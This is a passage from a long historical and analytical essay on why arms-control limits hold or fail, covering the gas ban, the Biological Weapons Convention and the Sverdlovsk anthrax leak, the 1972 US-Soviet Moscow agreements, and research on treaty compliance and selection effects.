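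Legro faces a similar rival explanation for bombing. The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill attacked Berlin to draw German bombers away from the RAF's fighter airfields. Legro answers that little direct evidence supports this, and that the fighter force was not yet in its worst trouble on 24 August.

It is also unclear where military cultures come from. A reviewer of the book in which Legro expanded this study called it careful and insightful, but thought Legro still had to explain whose preferences matter and how they arise. If armies disliked gas because it had failed to break the stalemate in the First World War, their culture partly reflected a sound judgement that the weapon was disappointing, and the limit would have held largely because neither side was giving up much.

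Some military experts took gas seriously as a weapon. A British review in 1939 predicted that armies would use gas more in the next war than in the last, and the head of Germany's chemical forces thought an attacker could gain a good deal from surprise. But the temptation to break the ban on gas was weaker than the temptation to break the limits on submarine warfare, because submarines gave Germany its best chance of cutting off British trade. Low military interest in gas and fear of retaliation probably reinforced each other, since a modest threat is enough to deter a general who expects little from a weapon.

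### The advantage of "none"

The ban on gas was also the kind of obvious limit that Schelling thought enemies could settle on without talking. "No gas" needs no further definition, while a rule that allowed some gas would have to specify how much, where and against whom.

The three restraints of the Second World War fit this idea well. A submarine captain had to decide whether a ship was a merchant vessel, and whether it still counted as one if it carried a gun or radioed the submarine's position. Bomber crews had to hit factories and railways in the middle of cities, often at night, and could not do it accurately. People on the ground could not tell a bomb that had missed a factory from one aimed at their homes. The two limits that collapsed were the ones that allowed some attacks and forbade others. Clarity predicts which limits held and which collapsed as well as Legro's theory does, but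 it cannot explain why Germany broke one limit first and Britain the other.

However, a clear limit also makes any accident look like a violation, as a single cloud of gas did at Anzio. If the two armies had retaliated for every apparent violation, they could have ended the agreement several times. It survived because each was willing to believe that the other had made a mistake. Legro's evidence suggests that even a simple limit needs people on both sides who want to keep it.

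A complete ban also has borderline cases. In Vietnam, the United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale and maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover them. Most members of the United Nations disagreed.

After 1945, governments again used gas mainly against people who could not retaliate with gas. Iraq used it against Iran from 1983 and later against its own Kurdish population, and Syria's government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. Statistical studies of the laws of war also find that reciprocity matters for compliance. Even so, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a chapter in a book on fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention, credits the Protocol with upholding the norm against such weapons through serious challenges.

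### A ban on possession without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, since they act slowly and unpredictably. They also worried that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons that left out the harder problem of gas. The Soviet Union at first wanted to deal with both together but accepted the British approach in 1971.

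The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers the means to deliver them in war. Members had nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful uses. The treaty had to allow peaceful work because doctors and vaccine makers use the same organisms, but this meant that an inspector would often have had to judge what a laboratory was for.

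There were no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The convention also dropped the reciprocity of the Geneva Protocol. Members of the convention accept the ban in all circumstances, which *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* reads as binding them whatever anyone else does. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which does have inspectors, contains the same promise. Most members of the Protocol have withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the newer treaties. The threat to answer in kind had helped to protect the ban on gas, but members of the convention gave it up and would have to respond in some other way if one of them cheated.

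### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents, along with the United States and Britain. It had worked on biological weapons for decades and expanded the work after signing. In 1973 it created an organisation, later known as Biopreparat, that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines and did some real civilian work. Its main task was to develop biological weapons with the new methods of molecular biology.

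Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He said it had more than 30,000 staff, and that the whole programme had about 60,000, including those in the military's own laboratories and those working on diseases of crops and livestock. Outsiders cannot check these figures properly, since many employees did legitimate research or did not know what their work was for. But defectors, western visitors and later Russian statements all describe a very large effort. Alibek said the weapons were meant for a total war with the United States and its allies, including attacks on cities.

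Soviet leaders had several reasons to cheat. Prominent scientists had persuaded them that the country was falling behind in biology, and military money was a way to catch up. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, even though Nixon had opened or converted American facilities. Their own government hid its programme behind civilian laboratories, so they could easily imagine that others did the same, and the convention provided for no inspections that could prove them wrong.

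### How investigators explained Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, an animal disease that sometimes infects humans. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the US government raised the matter with the Soviet government in March 1980, while the convention's members were holding their first review conference.

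The Soviet explanation was plausible because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people did buy uninspected meat. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988 and persuaded some of them, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision in 1969. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records, so outsiders had little evidence to check the story against.

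The evidence came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept notes and tissue from their autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the disease, which would have attacked the gut first if they had caught it from infected meat. In 1992 Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin went to the city with a small team, interviewed relatives and survivors, and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill.

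Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Animals had died in several villages farther out on the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Bad meat could not have produced a pattern that followed the wind. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994 and counted at least 66 deaths.

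By then the Russian government had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said so in May 1992. In April he had issued a decree against work on biological weapons, and that year Russia told the convention's other members that a Soviet offensive programme had continued until March 1992. Its declaration gave few details. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors, and later officials moved away from Yeltsin's account.

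### What a broken ban can still do

The Soviet Union violated the convention for the whole of its almost seventeen years as a member, and no biological war followed. This is weak evidence that the ban worked, because the superpowers never fought each other directly and nuclear weapons gave both a strong reason not to. The restraint on gas, by contrast, held through years of fighting in which either side in the war could have abandoned it.

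Nixon had given up American biological weapons more than two years before the convention, so it did not stop the United States from building an arsenal that it wanted. It did make it harder for later presidents to change course, and it gave other countries a reason not to start. It probably helped that the United States and Britain lost little by complying. A ban without inspection is much safer when neither side can gain a decisive lead by secretly breaking it. The Soviet programme did not give Moscow such a lead, because the United States and Britain could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

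The convention changed how the Soviet Union could use its biological weapons. A government that denies having a weapon cannot threaten anyone with it, boast about it or openly train an army to fight with it. This may have kept biological weapons out of Cold War crises. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so it is useful mainly for attack. The convention may even have made the programme more attractive to Soviet planners, because their rivals had stopped competing and were paying less attention.

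The victims in Sverdlovsk died in peacetime from a weapon that nobody fired, so a ban on use could not have saved them. They could have been saved if the Soviet government had obeyed the ban on possession. Their deaths are the clearest harm from the decision to do without inspections.

Inspections might not have been enough. After Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that looked far too large for peaceful work, but their hosts offered explanations and kept them out of some rooms. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's model requires, roughly, that inspections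 avoid both problems, which is unusually hard in biology.

Even after Pasechnik gave London and Washington detailed evidence of the breach, they were slow to respond. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised it with Gorbachev in private in 1990. They were negotiating with him over German unification and nuclear arms, and a public accusation might have strengthened his opponents at home.

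## Three agreements signed in Moscow in May 1972

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received President Richard Nixon in Moscow six weeks after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Over five days, the two governments signed three agreements that limited their rivalry in different ways. On 25 May they agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. On 26 May they froze the number of their long-range missiles and gave up most of their defences against each other's missiles. On 29 May they promised in general terms not to seek advantage at each other's expense. The agreements fared very differently, even though the rivals, leaders and political mood were the same for all three.

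### Collisions and mock attacks

American and Soviet forces met far more often at sea than on land. In the 1950s their most dangerous encounters were in the air, when American planes flew along the Soviet coast, and sometimes over it, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died in these encounters, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*.

Satellites later took over much of this work, but by then the Soviet Union was building an ocean-going navy. Its ships followed American aircraft carriers to watch them and often got in their way. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while planes take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its bow can stop flight operations. American destroyers tried to block the Soviet ships, and in May 1967 the USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later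 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, the same month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* and lost two sailors. McKinney thinks the Soviet leaders feared that one of their young, inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation.

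Neither government wanted to stop watching the other. In *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), the National Security Council asked American officials to examine the military and intelligence side of the talks before they began. After the first round, in October 1971, Die Zeit reported in *Moskau* that the sides had expressly recognised the freedom to manoeuvre on the high seas, including to observe an opponent. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs ran the talks and kept them away from political attention.

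### The rules and the navies' own channel

The Incidents at Sea Agreement applies on and over the high seas. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, and the Federation of American Scientists set out its main rules:

- Ships operating near each other must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and must not hinder the other side's formations.
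- Ships may watch the other navy but must not embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, throw objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships or make mock attacks.
- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything it plans that could endanger ships or aircraft.

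A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

In these encounters the captains were playing Chicken, in Oye's sense. Under the agreement, captains must follow the international rules of the road, which determine which of two ships must give way based on their positions, not their flags. A captain who gives way under such a rule loses little prestige, and the other captain has less reason to test his nerve. Captains can still abuse the rule by placing their ships where a carrier would have to turn, so the ban on hindering formations was a useful addition.

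Most of the rules are imprecise. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused. The U.S. Naval Institute says an agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way, with a promise that the sides could return to the subject. Two captains can therefore disagree about what "well clear" means, and their superiors have to resolve the disagreement afterwards.

The American and Soviet navies send complaints through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations of their officers meet every year to review the incidents. According to Winkler in *Trust Began with a Lie*, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation before the first review, in May 1973, to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much hardly arises here, because the crew targeted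 by a mock attack can see and photograph it.

### How far incidents fell

Almost everyone who has written about the agreement says that incidents became rarer, but the figures are poor.

| Source | Before the agreement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedrozo, citing Eric McVadon | 100 a year | 40 a year, two years later |
| Die Zeit | Over 100 in total, 1945 to 1971 | No figure |
| Winkler's lists | About 250 in total, 1945 to 1972 | Over 300 in total, 1972 to 2016 |

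Pedrozo takes the drop from 100 to 40 second-hand from McVadon, a retired admiral. It doesn't fit with Die Zeit's count of just over 100 in 26 years, unless one source counted every complaint and the other only serious encounters. Winkler's totals, as Bogart reports them in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, average about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, but the two figures aren't comparable because the later list includes incidents with China. An agreement that invites each navy to report violations may also lead to more reports of minor ones.

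Better relations in the early 1970s and Soviet officers' growing experience may also explain the fall. The most convincing evidence that the Incidents at Sea Agreement contributed is that each navy changed particular habits after the other complained. In 1983, a bad year for relations, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He added that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. Winkler quotes him in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

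### The agreement under strain

The agreement's first serious test came during the Middle East war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo says there were no serious incidents between them. Lyle Goldstein and Yuri Zhukov, who used Russian accounts, describe Soviet ships practising attacks on the American carriers. If so, the navies avoided collisions but complied less well with the ban on simulated attacks. McKinney complains that Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement, used virtually no Russian sources, so the usual account of good compliance may reflect mainly American sources.

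In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials complained that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April, and reported two more incidents later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets might then claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were somewhat hurt and kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

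Three years later, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreed channel, and the harassment stopped. American delegates found the Soviets very conciliatory at the next review. One of them, Captain Edward Melanson, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The American officers saw the agreement as a technical arrangement, so each navy could have its own reason for keeping it.

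The agreement did not apply in territorial waters. The United States believed the law allowed warships to pass peacefully through another country's territorial waters without permission, but the Soviet Union disagreed. From 1979 the United States sent ships to assert such rights. On 12 February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* off Crimea. Newsbeast's *Τhe bumping incident* reports limited damage and no injuries.

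The navies still discussed it at that summer's review. A Soviet admiral called such operations unnecessarily provocative, and Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and advised his government to back off. At Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively. This settled a legal dispute that better seamanship could not have resolved, although the talks between the navies seem to have helped.

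### Its condition today

Russia took over the agreement after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the reviews have become irregular. Stars and Stripes reported that the navies held none between November 2013 and a meeting in 2015, a period in which Russia annexed Crimea. They met again in 2017, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a meeting in 2018. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Российская газета's *Россия и США обсудили предотвращение инцидентов в открытом море и в воздухе* (2021) reported that Russia's defence ministry expected another round in 2022. Neither navy appears to have announced one since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

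The encounters have also become rougher. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring the drone down. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) calls this the first physical contact between the two militaries since the invasion of Ukraine. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had stopped in autumn 2021.

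Russian officials have again suggested fixed distances. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the idea is worth considering because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. Russia also says it still wants agreements with other countries on preventing incidents at sea. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss one, after three encounters between Danish forces and Russian warships in little over a year (Карташов, 2026, *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*).

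### What SALT I froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and the first round produced two agreements. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them indefinitely.

The Interim Agreement mainly stopped construction. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, or convert light-missile launchers for modern heavy missiles (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). A protocol set ceilings for missiles on submarines (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *SALT I Text*). The sides could reach those ceilings only by retiring older missiles.

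| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Ceiling on submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers (no limit) | About 450 | About 150 |

The Soviet Union ended up with more missiles because it had been building them quickly while the United States had stopped adding launchers. The Americans accepted this partly because they had more bombers and were well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

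The ABM Treaty originally let each country defend two areas, with 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

Banning missile defences was supposed to keep both sides vulnerable and so remove two incentives that defences create. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise attack, which would make striking first more attractive. The other side would also have to build more missiles to be sure of getting through. In 1967, Soviet Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had thought it odd to ban defences, and told President Lyndon Johnson that the weapons to worry about were the ones that killed people.

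### Why the agreement left warheads free

The Interim Agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) allowed one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and had deployed some by 1970. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973.

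Both governments proposed a ban in the spring of 1970, but each wrote terms the other could not accept. The United States wanted to forbid tests and deployment and to send inspectors to Soviet sites. The test ban would have kept the Soviet Union from learning what the Americans already knew, and Moscow would not admit inspectors. The Soviet Union proposed to forbid production and deployment but allow tests. It could then have caught up, and the Americans would have had no good way to check what Soviet factories were making.

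Limits on launchers were also easier to verify than limits on warheads, because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so both could monitor the freeze without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of bargain.

Warhead numbers then rose quickly, a large-scale substitution that the agreements allowed. By common estimates, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and 9,200 in 1979, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 5,000. By the mid-1980s each side had around 10,000. The original military argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty had just restricted those defences, but neither side stopped building MIRVs.

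MIRVs could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 and has none left. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The real situation was safer because neither side could find all of the other's missile submarines. Even so, Kissinger, who had overseen the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

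### How the limits ended

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both sides said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings and limited missiles with MIRVs. Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe its limits until the end of 1985, according to Fakti.bg's *November 17, 1969*.

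The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s it survived both Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space and a Soviet violation. The Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, although the treaty allowed such radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. American satellites found the radar in 1983, well before it could work, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Nationwide missile defences take years to build and are hard to hide, so the United States had a long time to respond.

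On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended in June 2002. He wanted missile defences against smaller states and terrorists, and the treaty forbade these defences even though they were not aimed at Russia. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

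No sudden arms race followed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The two presidents had signed a treaty reducing deployed warheads weeks earlier. But in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, and described them as an answer to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but defenders of the ABM Treaty had expected this kind of response. The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, according to РБК's *В США заявили о возобновлении диалога с военными России на высоком уровне*. Aris (2026) reports in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* that Russia had suspended talks on nuclear arms control by late May.

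### Stable deterrence or competition by other means?

For a long time most writers described the 1972 treaties as a victory for the theory of stable deterrence. On this view, leaders in both countries had learned that neither country could win a nuclear war or protect its cities. They gave up defences to make sure each side could retaliate, so neither had much to gain from striking first. The treaties also let each government plan against a known number of launchers. Schelling and Halperin had set out similar aims a decade earlier.

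Drawing on declassified American records, James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that Nixon and Kissinger privately rejected mutual vulnerability and valued nuclear superiority. But Congress was turning against missile defence. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on whether to stop it, and the vice-president broke the tie. Nixon therefore traded away a system that he might soon have lost without getting anything in return, as Hughes had done with the Pacific bases in 1922. In public he defended the result by appealing to mutual vulnerability, although he did not believe in it.

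John Maurer, whose article on the purposes of arms control identified treaties that lock in an advantage as a distinct type, developed this reading in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022). He argues that parts of the Nixon administration used SALT to stop the Soviet Union from competing in numbers of weapons, where it was gaining, while the United States went on competing in technology. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green similarly argues that American leaders thought the nuclear balance was much more delicate than deterrence theory implied, and that they used arms control to steer the arms race towards the quality of weapons.

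In 1972, US Defence Secretary Melvin Laird made his support for the agreements conditional on funding for a new missile submarine, a new bomber and cruise missiles. This suggests that the government did not think it had made the nuclear balance safe. If it had thought so, it would have had less reason to spend so much on changing that balance.

But a competitive motive does not show that a treaty had a competitive effect, or that the plan worked. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. Once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, many Americans began to worry that a first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. Within about ten years, the advantage the United States had protected at SALT had become a danger. Green would answer that American submarines, sensors and accuracy were also improving, and that Soviet leaders were worried too. Nobody can settle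 this from American records alone, because a treaty stabilises deterrence only if both sides come to feel safer.

The competitive reading fits the Interim Agreement best. The freeze left the most important competition untouched and probably increased spending on it. The older reading is stronger for the ABM Treaty. Whatever Nixon believed, neither country built a nationwide defence for thirty years, so each had less reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. Neither built one partly because the technology was expensive and did not work very well.

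### A promise not to seek advantage

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the twelve-point *Basic Principles of Relations* on 29 May. It says the two countries have no alternative to "peaceful coexistence" in the nuclear age. They promise to exercise restraint and do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They also recognise that efforts to obtain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" are inconsistent with these aims.

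Unlike the other agreements, the Basic Principles of Relations names hardly any forbidden action. It comes close to requiring each side to give up the goal of winning, so the term "conduct limit" fits it awkwardly. A naval officer can tell whether a gun is pointing at him, but any arms sale, loan or treaty with a third country might count as seeking advantage.

The Soviet leaders cared a great deal about the document, which they saw as American recognition that they were equals. Kissinger had worked on it with them in secret, from a Soviet draft. They took "peaceful coexistence" to rule out war between the superpowers but not the struggle between social systems or support for national liberation movements. Brezhnev told his party's congress in 1976 that détente, the easing of tension between East and West, did not abolish the laws of class struggle.

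The American government thought the promise of restraint was the important part. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the principles were a standard for judging Soviet behaviour, not a legal contract. He did not usually hold American behaviour to it. In the early 1970s he was working to push the Soviet Union out of the Middle East, where it was Egypt's main arms supplier. The political scientist Alexander George later called the document a pseudo-agreement in important respects, because similar words concealed different expectations.

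In June 1973 the two governments added an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Each promised to refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, its allies and other countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security" (Alpha History, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*). They also agreed to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed possible.

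**The Middle East, 1973.** Less than four months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders learned of the attack a few days beforehand and did not tell Washington, though Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June that war was coming. Both superpowers then flew weapons to their allies. When Israel kept advancing after a ceasefire, Brezhnev proposed a joint Soviet-American force and said he might act alone if the United States refused. The Americans raised the alert level of their forces, and the crisis passed within days. Americans could accuse Moscow of concealing the planned attack and threatening to intervene. The Soviets could reply that Kissinger had given Israel leeway to break the ceasefire and had excluded them from the peace talks. Both complaints had some merit, and the text included no way to decide between them.

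When Portugal gave up Angola in 1975, three movements fought for control. The Soviet Union armed one, and Cuba sent thousands of soldiers to help it. The United States secretly financed the other two, and South Africa invaded on their side. Congress cut off the American money, and the movement with Soviet and Cuban support won. Many Americans saw the Soviet and Cuban intervention as a plain case of unilateral advantage, while Soviet officials saw it as legitimate help for a liberation movement against South Africa and the CIA. President Gerald Ford stopped using the word détente during his election campaign the next year.

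In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, killed its communist leader and installed another. The Soviet leaders believed they were saving a friendly government on their border. Carter treated the invasion as a threat to the Persian Gulf. He shelved SALT II, cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. By then hardly anyone on either side expected the Basic Principles to restrain either government.

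The document does not deserve all the blame for this. The superpowers would have competed in Angola without it, and they did avoid fighting each other, which was one of its aims. History.ru's account of détente, *ПРО и ОСВ-1*, puts more weight on weapons. It blames American cruise missiles and the Soviet decision to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe, which it calls a serious miscalculation. But the document's broad promise may have done some harm, because it set a standard that both governments were bound to fail, so each could see the other's ordinary rivalry as bad faith.

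### Precision, management and cost

| | Incidents at Sea | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Basic Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Dangerous behaviour at close quarters | Launchers, interceptors and radars | Seeking advantage |
| Who handled complaints | Naval officers, through attachés and a yearly review | A joint commission of officials | The leaders and their diplomats |
| What keeping it cost | Harassment that sometimes had its uses | More launchers and nationwide defences | Allies and influence around the world |
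| After Afghanistan | Reviews continued | Both sides kept most limits without a ratified SALT II | Neither side relied on it |

Precise wording helps, but it doesn't fully explain why some of these agreements worked better than others. The missile agreements were far more exact than the rules at sea, and engineers could see from the terms what they were still free to build. "Well clear" is almost as vague as "restraint", but it worked better because officers who knew ships met every year and could discuss particular manoeuvres. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the channel between the navies changed their behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had.

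The officers handled the agreement well, but they could not prevent the collisions off Crimea, because their governments wanted opposite things there. The navies could give up mock attacks without losing anything they badly wanted, but no committee of professionals could have persuaded Moscow to abandon its allies in Angola, or persuaded Washington to invite the Soviet Union back into Egypt. The ABM Treaty suggests that what a side gives up by keeping a limit matters most. Its text was precise and its commission still met, but it ended once one side wanted what it forbade and no longer feared the response.

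Three cases can't separate these causes cleanly, because the agreement that required the sides to give up the least also had the best managers. But the later debate over copying the naval rules for China suggests that how much each side must give up matters. Pedrozo, who opposes the idea, says the Soviet and American navies both wanted free access to the world's oceans, while China and the United States disagree about what foreign warships may do near China's coast. Much of the harassment has also come from fishing boats and civilian patrol vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. McKinney thinks the bargain at Jackson Hole is a better model for the South China Sea, with China acknowledging some American rights and the United States quietly asserting them less often.

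## What studies of many agreements find

With dozens or hundreds of agreements instead of the three from Moscow, researchers can compare cases that differ in one respect and are alike in others. But governments choose which agreements to sign. If rivals agree only to what they would have done anyway, they will have an excellent record of compliance, and researchers can't tell from that record whether agreements work.

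### The selection objection

Around the end of the Cold War, several scholars of law and politics found that governments kept most of their treaties, though hardly anyone punished those who didn't. Two of these scholars, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, blamed most breaches on vague wording, governments that lacked the means to comply, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. They thought punishment was costly and could set off a long series of retaliations.

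In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse will probably choose easier music, so she has learned very little about the effect of the cuts. Similarly, governments tend to avoid treaties they expect to break.

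Downs and his co-authors define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe depth directly, so the researchers estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend in earlier years. They admit that both estimates are crude.

A small example shows how misleading the raw figures can be. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals could each sign a limit. Without an agreement, the chance that both sides hold back is 90 per cent in each of 50 easy pairs and 20 per cent in each of 50 hard pairs. In the first row of the table, 40 easy pairs and 10 hard pairs sign, and signing changes nobody's conduct. In the second row, 10 easy pairs and 40 hard pairs sign, and signing raises a hard pair's chance of restraint to 50 per cent.

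| | Signing pairs that hold back, on average | Other pairs that hold back, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy pairs sign, and agreements do nothing | 38 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Mostly hard pairs sign, and agreements help them | 29 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

A useless agreement looks very effective in the first row, and a useful one looks harmful in the second. Researchers therefore can't interpret the difference without knowing which kinds of rivals sign.

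Downs and his co-authors argue that real agreements mostly resemble the first row, because deep ones need more enforcement than states can usually provide. In their model, two countries tax each other's imports at 100 per cent and consider a mutual cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even threatening to end it permanently can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. In the contest, tighter spending caps were harder to keep for the same reason.

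The record of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II would have allowed each side 40 per cent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985, and 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons in total. START I, by contrast, cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, without strong provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as a counterexample because the Soviet system that would have built those weapons was disappearing.

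Trade provides better evidence for their view, because its enforcement rules became stricter over time. Under the main postwar trade agreement, a country accused of a violation could veto retaliation, and members authorised it only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation against a continuing violation unless every member objects. They probably wouldn't have made retaliation easier if enforcement made no difference.

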